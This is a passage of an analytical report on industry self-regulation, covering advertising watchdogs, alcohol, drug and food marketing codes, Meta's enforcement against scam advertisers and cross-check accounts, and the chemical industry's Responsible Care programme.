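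In the UK, the Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP), which represent the industry, write the advertising codes, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces them. Asbof, an industry board, funds the system through a 0.1% levy on advertising spending. It doesn't tell the ASA which advertisers have paid, which makes it harder for the ASA to favour its funders. Anyone can complain, and a council decides whether an advertisement broke the rules. Noel and Babor (2016), in *Does industry self-regulation protect young people from exposure to alcohol marketing?*, report that two-thirds of the council's members were independent of the advertising industry. The ASA can't impose fines, but it can publish its rulings and ask media companies not to carry an advertisement.

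In 2025 the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints, mostly from the public, concerning 25,397 advertisements. ASA and CAP's work led advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 advertisements that year, according to the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*. NAD closed 143 cases, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). It fully accepted the advertiser's claims in only six of the 92 cases where it ruled on the claims themselves. Companies choose their rivals' weakest claims to challenge, so the low acceptance rate doesn't mean that most American advertisements are misleading.

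### When an advertiser refuses to comply

NAD's decisions have no legal force, but television networks and online platforms may pull an advertisement it has criticised. NAD can also refer an advertiser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices deceptive advertising. It referred advertisers to the government in 12 of the cases it closed in 2025. Mondaq's *Inside NAD 2025* reports that an FTC official said that year the agency would keep taking these referrals. In the UK, the ASA can turn to public authorities such as the Gambling Commission and the medicines regulator. Neither self-regulator has much power over advertisers with no reputation to protect, such as scammers on social media.

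A dispute with AT&T tested how far NAD could control a very large company. In October 2025 AT&T ran an advertisement that counted NAD's past findings against its rival T-Mobile. NAD's rules forbid companies from using its findings in promotions, so BBB National Programs (2025) demanded that AT&T remove the material immediately. AT&T sued, arguing that it had never signed anything binding it to the rules. In December NAD withdrew its demand and AT&T dropped the case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025). T-Mobile complained that AT&T had made clear it would "bury them in endless, expensive litigation".

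Meanwhile, T-Mobile had cited the lawsuit in refusing to take part in a case AT&T had brought over claims about its 5G network. BBB National Programs referred T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general. In January 2026 the appeal board found that T-Mobile had also failed to follow recommendations in a separate case about its cost-savings claims (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Finds T-Mobile Failed to Comply with Panel Recommendations*, 2026).

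AT&T's size probably helped it, since a small advertiser could hardly have threatened NAD with years of litigation. But the rule at issue protected NAD's own procedures, and NAD had not been lenient about AT&T's claims to consumers. It had recommended changes to AT&T's advertising twice in September 2025, and it also ruled against Verizon and T-Mobile that year.

### Competitors as detectives

Competitors brought 106 of NAD's 143 cases in 2025. NAD's own monitoring produced 34, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. A company that loses sales to a rival's false claim has a strong reason to notice it, and may have the laboratory results to disprove it. For example, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, which make leading weight-loss drugs, brought at least nine cases against clinics, pharmacies and other sellers of compounded versions of those drugs.

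Competitors mainly look for violations that hurt them. They have little reason to report a misleading practice that the whole industry profits from, just as Nasdaq's market makers had little reason to report each other for keeping spreads wide. NAD tries to fill this gap with its own monitoring, which focuses on things such as advertising to vulnerable people and claims that consumers can't check themselves.

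Competitors can also use complaints to harm each other, and a self-regulator may listen to some companies more than others. Noel and Babor describe an investigation by the Marin Institute, a campaign group, into 78 complaints that the main trade body for American spirits handled from 2004 to 2007. The trade body was 12.7 times more likely to uphold a complaint from the industry than one from outside it. It was also three times more likely to find against an advertisement if the advertiser had no representative on the trade body's board.

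This looks like selective enforcement, but companies may know the code well and file only strong complaints, and board members may take more care to follow the code. These figures don't compare advertisements with similarly serious problems, as a fair test would.

### What outsiders found in alcohol advertising

Alcohol advertising has had more independent checks than most. Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017), in *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing*, reviewed 19 studies in which researchers, expert panels, students or others judged advertisements against a specific code. Every study found breaches. Five started with advertisements that researchers already suspected and reported that all of them broke the code, so their results can't be used to estimate how common breaches are. The studies that used random samples or complete surveys are more informative, and found breach rates of 12–86%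 for television advertisements and 0–52% for magazine advertisements. One study of digital marketing found a rate of 74%.

These ranges are so wide partly because methods differ. One study of American beer advertisements found violation rates from 60% to 100%, depending on how the researchers calculated violations. Two studies of American magazines found breaches in only 2–4% of advertisements.

A more direct test is to take advertisements that outsiders have judged to be in breach, complain about them and see what the self-regulator does. Noel and Babor collected the results of several such tests:

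| Place and date | Who judged the advertisements | What the self-regulator did |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1986–87 | Members of the public | Rejected all but one of the complaints about 16 advertisements |
| Australia, 1998–99 | University students | Apparently never considered the complaints about nine advertisements |
| Australia, 2004–05 | Experts | Upheld no complaints about 14 advertisements |
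| Five EU countries | Young people | Upheld 5 of 47 complaints about appeal to youth |

Not every self-regulator rejected nearly everything. In Denmark, campaigners filed 59 complaints about alcohol marketing between 2000 and 2005 and won 37 of them.

Many breaches never lead to a complaint. In 2006 the European Forum for Responsible Drinking, an industry group, found 249 alcohol advertisements in 15 countries that did not comply with local rules. Only 50 had drawn a complaint, and self-regulators upheld just 15 complaints. The count of breaches came from the industry group itself, so public-health researchers can't have inflated it.

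### Whether outsiders read the codes too strictly

Self-regulators can reply, with some justification, that outside judges read the codes more strictly than the codes require. Zwarun and colleagues reported in 2005 that 75% of the American television advertisements they examined violated the intent of the rules on depicting alcohol, which an advertisement can do without breaking the wording of any rule. Researchers who want tighter limits on alcohol marketing may also be quick to see a breach.

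But a self-regulator's judges may be biased in the other direction, because the industry that appoints and pays them could lose revenue from their rulings. Moore and colleagues' experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents suggest that people can sincerely reach the conclusion that suits their side. When a rule is vague, neither a researcher's verdict nor a self-regulator's is a neutral measure of compliance.

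The ASA recently made its own estimate of compliance in online alcohol advertising. For its *Pulse Report* (2025), it gave a large language model the alcohol rules and examples of past rulings, then had the model assess nearly 6,000 paid advertisements from early 2025. ASA staff reviewed the advertisements the model flagged and a sample of the rest. They estimated that 96% very likely complied with the rules, about 2% very likely broke them and about 2% were borderline.

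The staff saw a possible breach in only about 40% of the advertisements that the model flagged. The model found about 65% of the problem advertisements, so it missed roughly 20 for every 100 it flagged. The ASA attributes the false alarms to the model's weaker judgment. That is plausible, but the ASA checked the model only against its own staff's opinions.

The result differs sharply from that of one study in the review by Noel, Babor and Robaina, which found that 86% of a set of British television alcohol advertisements broke the code. Both figures may be reasonable, because a search advertisement may contain only a few words, while a television advertisement can show a whole party, with many more chances to link drinking to popularity. The ASA's sample also included advertisements for pubs and events. To find out how much of the gap comes from differences in strictness, researchers and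 ASA staff would have to judge the same advertisements independently.

### Unlabelled influencer advertisements

How strictly a checker reads a rule matters much less when the rule is simple. The British code requires social media influencers to make it obvious when a post is an advertisement, for instance by labelling it "Ad". The ASA checked compliance itself, so the results don't depend on the judgment of hostile outsiders.

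In 2021 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) found that only 35% of influencers' advertisements on Instagram complied with disclosure rules. For its second audit, it collected over 50,000 pieces of content from 509 British accounts on Instagram and TikTok, and its staff reviewed a sample. About 57% of the advertisements complied, 9% had unclear labels and 34% had no label. The rise from 35% to 57% overstates the improvement, because the second audit covered a different set of accounts and added TikTok. Among the accounts the ASA had monitored in 2021, compliance rose from 35% to 49%, according to Lewis Silkin's *ASA publishes new report on influencer transparency* (2025). The ASA attributes part of the improvement to its own monitoring and enforcement.

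The newest audit found much worse compliance. The ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026) covers 276 travel advertisements that influencers posted in November 2025. Of these, 20% had adequate labels, 11% had inadequate ones and 69% had none. The ASA chose the travel sector because of its poor results in the previous audit, so these figures don't show that influencers in general became less honest. Still, the audit shows that most advertisements in a large sector can break a clear rule years after the self-regulator has identified the problem.

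This is weak enforcement of a good rule, but it isn't obviously selective. There are many violators, most of them small, and nothing in the audits suggests that the ASA was lenient for commercial reasons. It may lack the capacity to pursue them all. After the travel results, the ASA promised guidance for brands and discussions with influencers and their agents, though it also pointed out that failing to label an advertisement breaks the law.

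The ASA now looks for violations much more actively than it did in 2012. Proactive work took up 5% of its regulatory resources that year and 45% by the end of 2025, when its software was scanning nearly 60 million online advertisements a year. If the ASA keeps auditing the same kinds of advertising in the same way, it could eventually tell whether violations are falling, which it can't learn from counting complaints.

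### How detection shapes the record on drug promotion

Drug companies also police their own marketing in much of Europe. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015) studied how well this worked from 2004 to 2012 in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden*. They counted the rulings of the two countries' industry bodies and did not judge the advertisements themselves, so their figures leave out any violation that those bodies missed or excused.

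The British body found breaches in 597 of 933 cases, and the Swedish one in 536 of 916. That is more than one breach a week in each country, but they were detected in different ways. Swedish companies had to send copies of their promotional material to a physician the trade association had appointed, and this monitoring produced 47% of Swedish complaints. In the UK, monitoring produced two complaints in nine years. Doctors and other health professionals brought 40% of the British complaints, compared with 7% of the Swedish ones.

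Complaints and monitoring each seem to have missed breaches that were found through the other. Complaints in the UK exposed serious breaches over gifts and hospitality for doctors, while Sweden had no serious rulings under its equivalent rules. A monitor who reads advertisements won't find out about an improper dinner, but a guest or an employee might report it. Current and former industry employees made 45 complaints in the UK and none in Sweden.

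The Swedish records also show that rulings can fall while the rate of breaches rises. Rulings against companies fell by 23% over the period, but companies submitted 41% less material, so breaches per item submitted rose by about 30%. Companies may have moved some of their marketing to places that the monitor couldn't easily see.

Penalties were tiny in both countries. Between 2009 and 2012, British companies paid about €1 in charges for every €20,000 of sales, and Swedish companies about €1 for every €7,000. For a large company, the charge for a misleading advertisement could easily be less than the profit from the extra prescriptions it generated. Bad publicity may have deterred companies more than the charges did, but seven companies still committed more than ten serious breaches each.

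### Rules too narrow to catch the harm

A self-regulator can also enforce a rule perfectly and still fail the public if the rule doesn't cover the harmful conduct. In 2006, for example, large food companies launched a US programme, now part of BBB National Programs, and pledged to advertise only "better-for-you" products in children's programming. At first, each company defined the term itself. *Protecting Children From Harmful Food Marketing* notes that their definitions allowed high-sugar cereals and drinks containing 10% fruit juice. The pledges also didn't cover product packaging or prime-time shows that children watch with adults.

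In 2009, 98% of the participating companies' advertisements that children saw on children's programmes were for products high in fat, sugar or sodium, according to *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*. In a 2015 study, Kunkel and co-authors examined almost a thousand food advertisements from popular children's programmes in 2007 and 2013, grading the products on a government nutrition scale instead of the companies' own criteria. About 80% of the products advertised in 2013 fell into the poorest category, much the same as in 2007. A company could advertise many of those products and still keep its pledge, so this figure isn't a breach rate. Kunkel and co-authors blamed the industry's weak nutrition standards and the companies that had never joined the self-regulation programme.

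The companies adopted shared nutrition criteria in 2014. *Nutrition Recommendations and the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative's 2014 Approved Food and Beverage Product List* found that 53% of the products the programme then allowed exceeded the limits that four federal agencies recommended for ingredients such as sugar and sodium. Stricter enforcement wouldn't have kept those products off children's television, because the programme had approved them.

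Alcohol codes have a similar weakness. They typically allow an advertisement unless more than 30% of the audience is underage. Under that rule, a company can advertise on a programme with ten million viewers of whom 25% are underage, reaching 2.5 million young people, but not on one with 100,000 viewers of whom 40% are underage, where it would reach 40,000. In 2014 the FTC found, using industry data, that about 95% of alcohol advertisements on national television met the 30% standard. Yet Noel, Babor and Robaina concluded that young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had grown even as compliance improved.

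Critics and self-regulators can therefore both be right about the same advertisements, because critics count the harmful ones and self-regulators count those that break the rules. Asking what full compliance would achieve helps to tell weak rules from weak enforcement. It would put a label on every influencer's advertisement, but it would have left advertisements for many sugary products on children's television.

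Self-regulators can also point to better results elsewhere. British children saw an average of 3.2 alcohol advertisements a week on television in 2010 and about 0.7 in 2023, according to ASA (2024). But children watch much less television than they used to. It is still unclear whether self-regulation affects how much people drink. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* found no sound evidence in earlier reviews that it works or fails.

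Governments write narrow rules too. Since January 2026, British law has banned paid online advertisements for less healthy foods, and television advertisements for them before 9 p.m. But a company can still advertise its brand if it doesn't show a specific product the law covers, and businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt.

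## Internal documents and outside reviews of platform enforcement

When an online platform blocks an advertisement, it loses the advertiser's payment. The ASA loses almost nothing when it rules against an advertisement, and FINRA can fine a broker and keep collecting fees from it. A platform's customers don't elect its board, but they can take their business elsewhere, and a few spend a great deal. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they police their paying users.

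Platforms also know far more about violations than an SRO usually does, because they hold a copy of every post and advertisement. They rarely publish what they know, but journalists have obtained two sets of internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Extra review for important accounts

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described cross-check, a programme that gave prominent Facebook and Instagram users special treatment when they broke the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program* recounts that the newspaper relied on documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Company reviewers had concluded in 2019 that favouritism was widespread and "not publicly defensible", according to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*. Cross-check covered millions of accounts, and Engadget's *Meta's Oversight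 Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that it let posts Meta would otherwise have taken down receive billions of views.

Meta then asked its Oversight Board for an opinion. The Board reviews the company's moderation decisions and is meant to be independent, although Meta funds it. The Board published its findings in December 2022.

When Meta's systems judged that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it immediately. Posts by users on a cross-check list stayed up until someone had reviewed them again. A decision took more than five days on average, partly because Meta selected more posts than its reviewers could handle. Even if Meta eventually removed every violating post, most of a post's audience could have seen it by then.

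Listed users' posts also went to reviewers who could apply all of Meta's policies, including exceptions and rules that depend on context. Ordinary users' posts seldom reached such reviewers. Meta had clear criteria for listing business partners and government leaders, but it was less clear how journalists and civil society groups could get listed. The Board concluded that Meta had chosen which users to list largely for business reasons.

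The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to prioritize people whose posts matter for human rights, and to review those posts separately so they wouldn't compete with business partners' posts for reviewers' time. It said Meta should hide the most harmful posts during review and stop protecting commercially important users who often broke the rules. It also asked Meta to publish its criteria and visibly mark some protected accounts, such as those of politicians and business partners.

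In March 2023 Meta agreed to adopt most of the recommendations at least in part, but refused to mark protected accounts. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), since updated, promises that the changes will make the system more effective, accountable and equitable. In April 2024 Meta renamed the list-based part of cross-check "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review". Outsiders can't easily tell how much Meta's treatment of listed users changed, because they don't know who is on the lists.

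The Board depends on Meta for money and information, and it had previously accused the company of not being "fully forthcoming" about cross-check. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) argues that the Board's own design repeats some of the choices it criticised. Still, a reviewer funded by Meta had little reason to exaggerate the company's favouritism, so the Board's criticism of the lists is fairly strong evidence.

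### Revenue from scam advertisements

Reuters published three investigations in November and December 2025 based on another set of Meta documents, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta had projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion scam ads a day with clear signs of fraud. Those ads alone earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

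A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said the true figure was lower but would not give it. He also said Meta had made the estimate to validate its planned spending on safety. Staff who want a bigger safety budget may have a reason to estimate high, but even half the estimate would be about $8 billion a year.

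Meta executives aimed to cut this revenue from 10.1% of the total to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Stone said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025. The number of removals is hard to interpret without knowing how many scam advertisements Meta missed. Reports can also fall because users give up reporting. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers who had messaged users.

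Some of the scams didn't break Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples, staff found that only 23% violated its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and job offers from people falsely claiming to represent large technology companies. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules wouldn't have removed those, just as it wouldn't have kept approved sugary products off children's television.

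### How certain Meta had to be before a ban

Meta's software estimated the probability that an advertiser was committing fraud, and Meta banned the advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. Let *q* be the probability of fraud, *H* the harm from letting a fraudster continue and *C* the harm from banning an honest advertiser. A ban does less expected harm than inaction when

*q* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

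A threshold of 95% minimises harm only if *C* is 19 times *H*. That ratio is hard to defend if *H* includes victims' losses, because an honest advertiser can appeal a ban but a victim rarely gets the money back. If the software's estimates are accurate, about 90 of every 100 advertisers with a score of 90% are fraudsters, and Meta would have banned none of the 100.

Meta also had options between banning suspected fraudsters and doing nothing. Its advertisers compete in auctions, and from 2024 Meta made suspected fraudsters pay more to win. These "penalty bids" reduce the number of scam advertisements that users see, but Meta earns more from each one that still runs. According to Stone, scam reports and total advertising revenue both fell at least slightly in tests of the change, so it probably wasn't meant to raise profits. Meta could also have checked suspects' identities. A company that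 verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 each, or $2,000 for those 100 advertisers.

Meta also limited how much revenue its enforcement staff could give up. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit included losses from blocking honest advertisers by mistake. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, but the manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

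The limit was less restrictive than it looks because blocking an advertisement frees the space for another bidder. If a scammer would have paid $100 and the next bidder pays $80, blocking the scam costs Meta only $20. But the limit still gave staff a reason to stop enforcing, regardless of whether the remaining advertisers were honest.

### Protection for large advertisers

The 95% threshold and the revenue limit are evidence of lax enforcement. Other documents describe selective enforcement, in which Meta would flag a small advertiser at least eight times for promoting financial fraud before blocking it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open.

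Part of this gap could have an innocent explanation. If Meta's software wrongly flags 1% of honest advertisements, an honest company running 100 advertisements will get about one false strike, and one running 10,000 will get about 100. A fixed limit of eight strikes would ban honest large advertisers. Meta could have avoided this, without protecting large habitual fraudsters, by judging advertisers on the share of their advertisements that broke the rules.

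Meta sometimes kept a large advertiser even when a very high share of its advertisements were deceptive. In 2024 it found that more than half of the advertisements from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, were deceptive. Meta charged the company higher prices instead of banning it. Meta later cut ties with the company but didn't say when.

Most of Meta's Chinese advertising comes through 11 large agencies, which resell access to smaller ones. When Meta's software flagged an advertisement from one of these agencies, the advertisement kept running until a person reviewed it, as posts did under cross-check. The review could take days or never happen. One agency's website promised clients an 80% lower chance of suspension.

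Horwitz, the lead reporter, wrote advertisements promising a return of 10% a week and told three smaller agencies that he intended to break Meta's rules. They accepted his business, and the advertisements reached more than 20,000 users. In an earlier test without an agency, he had confirmed that Meta's systems could shut down a flagged advertisement immediately. The experiment was very small, but it comes closer than disciplinary statistics to comparing similar violations by favoured and ordinary customers.

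In May 2025 Meta staff examined 800 Chinese ad accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies that controlled them, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million a month, and first checked whether colleagues in charge of ad growth would object. Stone said these figures weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

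A leaker chose these documents, and Reuters chose which of them to describe. Meta's staff may have often decided to punish large advertisers despite the cost, in discussions that never reached a journalist. So we can't tell from the documents how often revenue decided a case. But one message is enough to show that it decided some cases, and disciplinary records almost never include the reason for leniency.

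### A crackdown that Meta reversed

Meta's Chinese business also provides evidence on whether the company could have enforced its rules better. In 2024, about 19% of its $18 billion in Chinese revenue came from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other prohibited content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and resumed admitting new agencies. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

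Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had asked staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Scammers may also have found ways around the team's methods. But Meta had shelved other measures that worked in tests, and managers decided in February 2025 to tolerate a permanently higher rate of misconduct from China. Lack of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rebound.

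### How Meta responded to governments

Meta expected up to $1 billion in penalties over scam advertising and estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. A November 2024 strategy document recorded a decision by Meta's leaders to act only in response to impending regulation, although Stone denied that this was the company's policy. Executives had also proposed concentrating enforcement on countries where they expected regulators to act soon. This is close to DeMarzo and colleagues' prediction that a self-regulator does just enough to keep the government from intervening.

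Taiwan raised the cost of leniency by requiring platforms to verify every advertiser's identity and threatening to fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company complied. Taiwan's government says that advertisements for investment scams fell by 96%. But it had also built its own software to scan for scams and a website where citizens could report them. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam advertisements by up to 29%.

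Meta's systems showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries instead, which recovered much of the lost revenue. A government that protects its own citizens can therefore make the problem worse elsewhere.

Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public Ad Library to check for scams, so Meta's staff found the most common search terms, ran the same searches and deleted any scams that appeared. Stone pointed out that this also removed the advertisements from Meta's platforms. But the search results no longer represented advertising on the platforms as a whole. If 5% of all advertisements are scams and staff clean up only the searches that regulators use, regulators will see almost none. Japan never imposed the verification rules that Meta had feared, and Meta used the same method in other countries. Van Koten's model also predicts less enforcement when a government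 can't observe what the self-regulator does.

Meta's staff estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion and reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $8 billion based on 2024 revenue. The company considered announcing universal verification in 2025 but dropped the plan. Late that year, Stone said verified advertisers supplied 70% of Meta's revenue.

### Lawsuits and the European investigation

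The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. The Consumer Federation of America and California's Santa Clara County followed in the spring of 2026, and in October Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam advertisements. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports that the state wants Meta to give up its profits from the advertisements and accept a court-appointed monitor. The complaint draws on the Reuters stories, so it doesn't independently confirm them, but it adds examples from Meta's Ad Library, including more than 2,000 versions of an advertisement that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days.

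In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act broadly shields platforms from liability for what other people post, including advertisements, but the protection has gaps. MediaPost's *Judge Largely Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scam Ads* describes a ruling that let users sue Meta for breaking promises in its terms of service. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a case in which a judge held that Section 230 didn't cover advertising text that Meta's AI tools had improved, though the plaintiffs still lost. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed two proposed class actions over nearly $30 million in investor losses because federal securities law barred the claims.

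The European Union may be a stronger backstop. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to do this for scam advertising (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It found that millions of deceptive advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that Meta had done too little to detect fake accounts or let users report scams. It suggested advertiser verification as a remedy.

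The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, well before the Reuters stories, and can examine evidence that journalists can't. But its findings are preliminary, and they concern weak enforcement in general, not favouritism towards large advertisers. According to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide revenue. On 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion, the maximum would exceed $12 billion, compared with the $1 billion in penalties Meta had once expected.

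### Whether avoiding mistakes justifies the protection

Meta defends cross-check mainly as a way to prevent mistakes. The company told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even if 99% were correct, that would leave a million mistakes. People can't double-check every decision, so Meta has to choose which ones to review again. Wrongly deleting a health ministry's warning during an epidemic would do much more damage than wrongly deleting a holiday photo.

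But a large audience also makes a harmful post more harmful. Suppose one account has ten times the audience of another, so that the harm from a mistaken removal (*C*) and the harm from a missed violation (*H*) are both ten times as large. The threshold *C*/(*C* + *H*) stays the same. The larger account therefore deserves a faster and more careful decision, but not a higher standard of proof or five extra days online. The same applies to an advertiser whose larger budget buys a larger audience.

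A higher threshold makes sense only if the harm from mistaken removals grows faster than the harm from missed violations. That could be true of an opposition politician's speech just before an election. It is much less likely for a company selling investments, because the main extra cost of mistakenly banning it is lost sales for the company and lost revenue for Meta.

Meta's conduct also doesn't fit well with the defence that it was trying to avoid mistakes. It gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, although accuracy was supposed to be the purpose of cross-check. Nor can a fear of mistakes explain why Meta kept Beijing Tengze after finding that most of its advertisements broke the rules, or why staff spared the big agencies. Avoiding mistakes justifies some extra review, but much of the protection described in these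 documents went well beyond that.

### Whether Meta is typical

Google had similar incentives, but it announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90%. Meta's staff studied online forums where scammers trade advice and concluded that advertising a scam was easier on Meta than on Google. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that Google required thorough identity checks and that TikTok was stricter than Meta. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. Meta's size explains some of that figure, but probably not the difference in verification.

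Users also sued Google, alleging that it advertised its app store as safe while allowing many fake cryptocurrency apps. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed the case under Section 230, so the ruling doesn't establish whether Google was careless. No comparable documents about large advertisers have emerged from Google or TikTok, but the lack of a leak isn't evidence that either company enforces its rules fairly.

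Since September 2023 the Digital Services Act has required platforms to submit a record to a public database for each decision to remove or restrict content in the EU. *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes that earlier transparency reports gave only totals, often for periods of six months or more. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) examined 353 million decisions by eight social media platforms, less than a quarter of the records at the time.

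*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) used the records to compare what kind of content each platform restricted, whether the platform considered it illegal or only against its own rules, what action the platform took and whether software made the decision. But the records don't include the user's audience or advertising budget, and the database leaves out violations that a platform found and allowed to stay up. Researchers therefore can't use its hundreds of millions of records to calculate whether platforms enforce their rules less often against large customers.

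A fair test would start with a random sample of posts and advertisements from large and small accounts, including those the platform had left alone. Independent reviewers would judge them without knowing who had published them, then compare their judgments with what the platform did and how long it took. This requires the platform's cooperation or a legal right to its data. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right of access to public data, but the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta was providing adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

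## Member comparisons in the chemical and nuclear industries

An accident at one chemical plant or reactor can hurt every company in the industry, whereas a scam advertisement on Facebook does Google little harm. Accidents also do physical harm, which researchers can measure directly. The gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* puts the losses from American chemical accidents at $3–5 billion a year.

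### Responsible Care before outside checks

Bhopal damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

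The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning, waste and worker safety. The codes specified procedures for companies to have but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

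### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the emissions that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The 130 companies that were members in 1990 owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

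Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. This could make a useless programme look effective, because dirty companies have more easy improvements left to make. It could also hide the benefits of a good programme, if members' plants were harder to clean up.

When King and Lenox controlled for differences such as size and initial pollution, members improved more slowly than non-members. They also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any fixed difference between companies. Membership had no statistically significant effect in that comparison, but few companies joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

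Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with the problem differently, by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme too. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changed, the programme would be the likely cause. This reasoning fails if Dow also uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, although the researchers did test statistically for signs of such problems.

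An early version of their study found that membership didn't reduce pollution relative to output, and in some tests raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%. The final version, published in 2013, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

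King and Lenox suggest that joining an environmental programme could make a company dirtier by giving it a "smoke screen". Outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, so a bad company could join, face less pressure and do less to reduce pollution. Both studies give stronger grounds for doubting that Responsible Care reduced pollution than for concluding that it made pollution worse.

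The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years King and Lenox studied, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that had nothing to do with the programme. The American Chemistry Council, as the trade association is now called, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, it's impossible to tell how much of that cut is due to the programme.

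### Why accidents may have fallen anyway

Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents, though the benefit could be large or fairly modest. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% of the same baseline.

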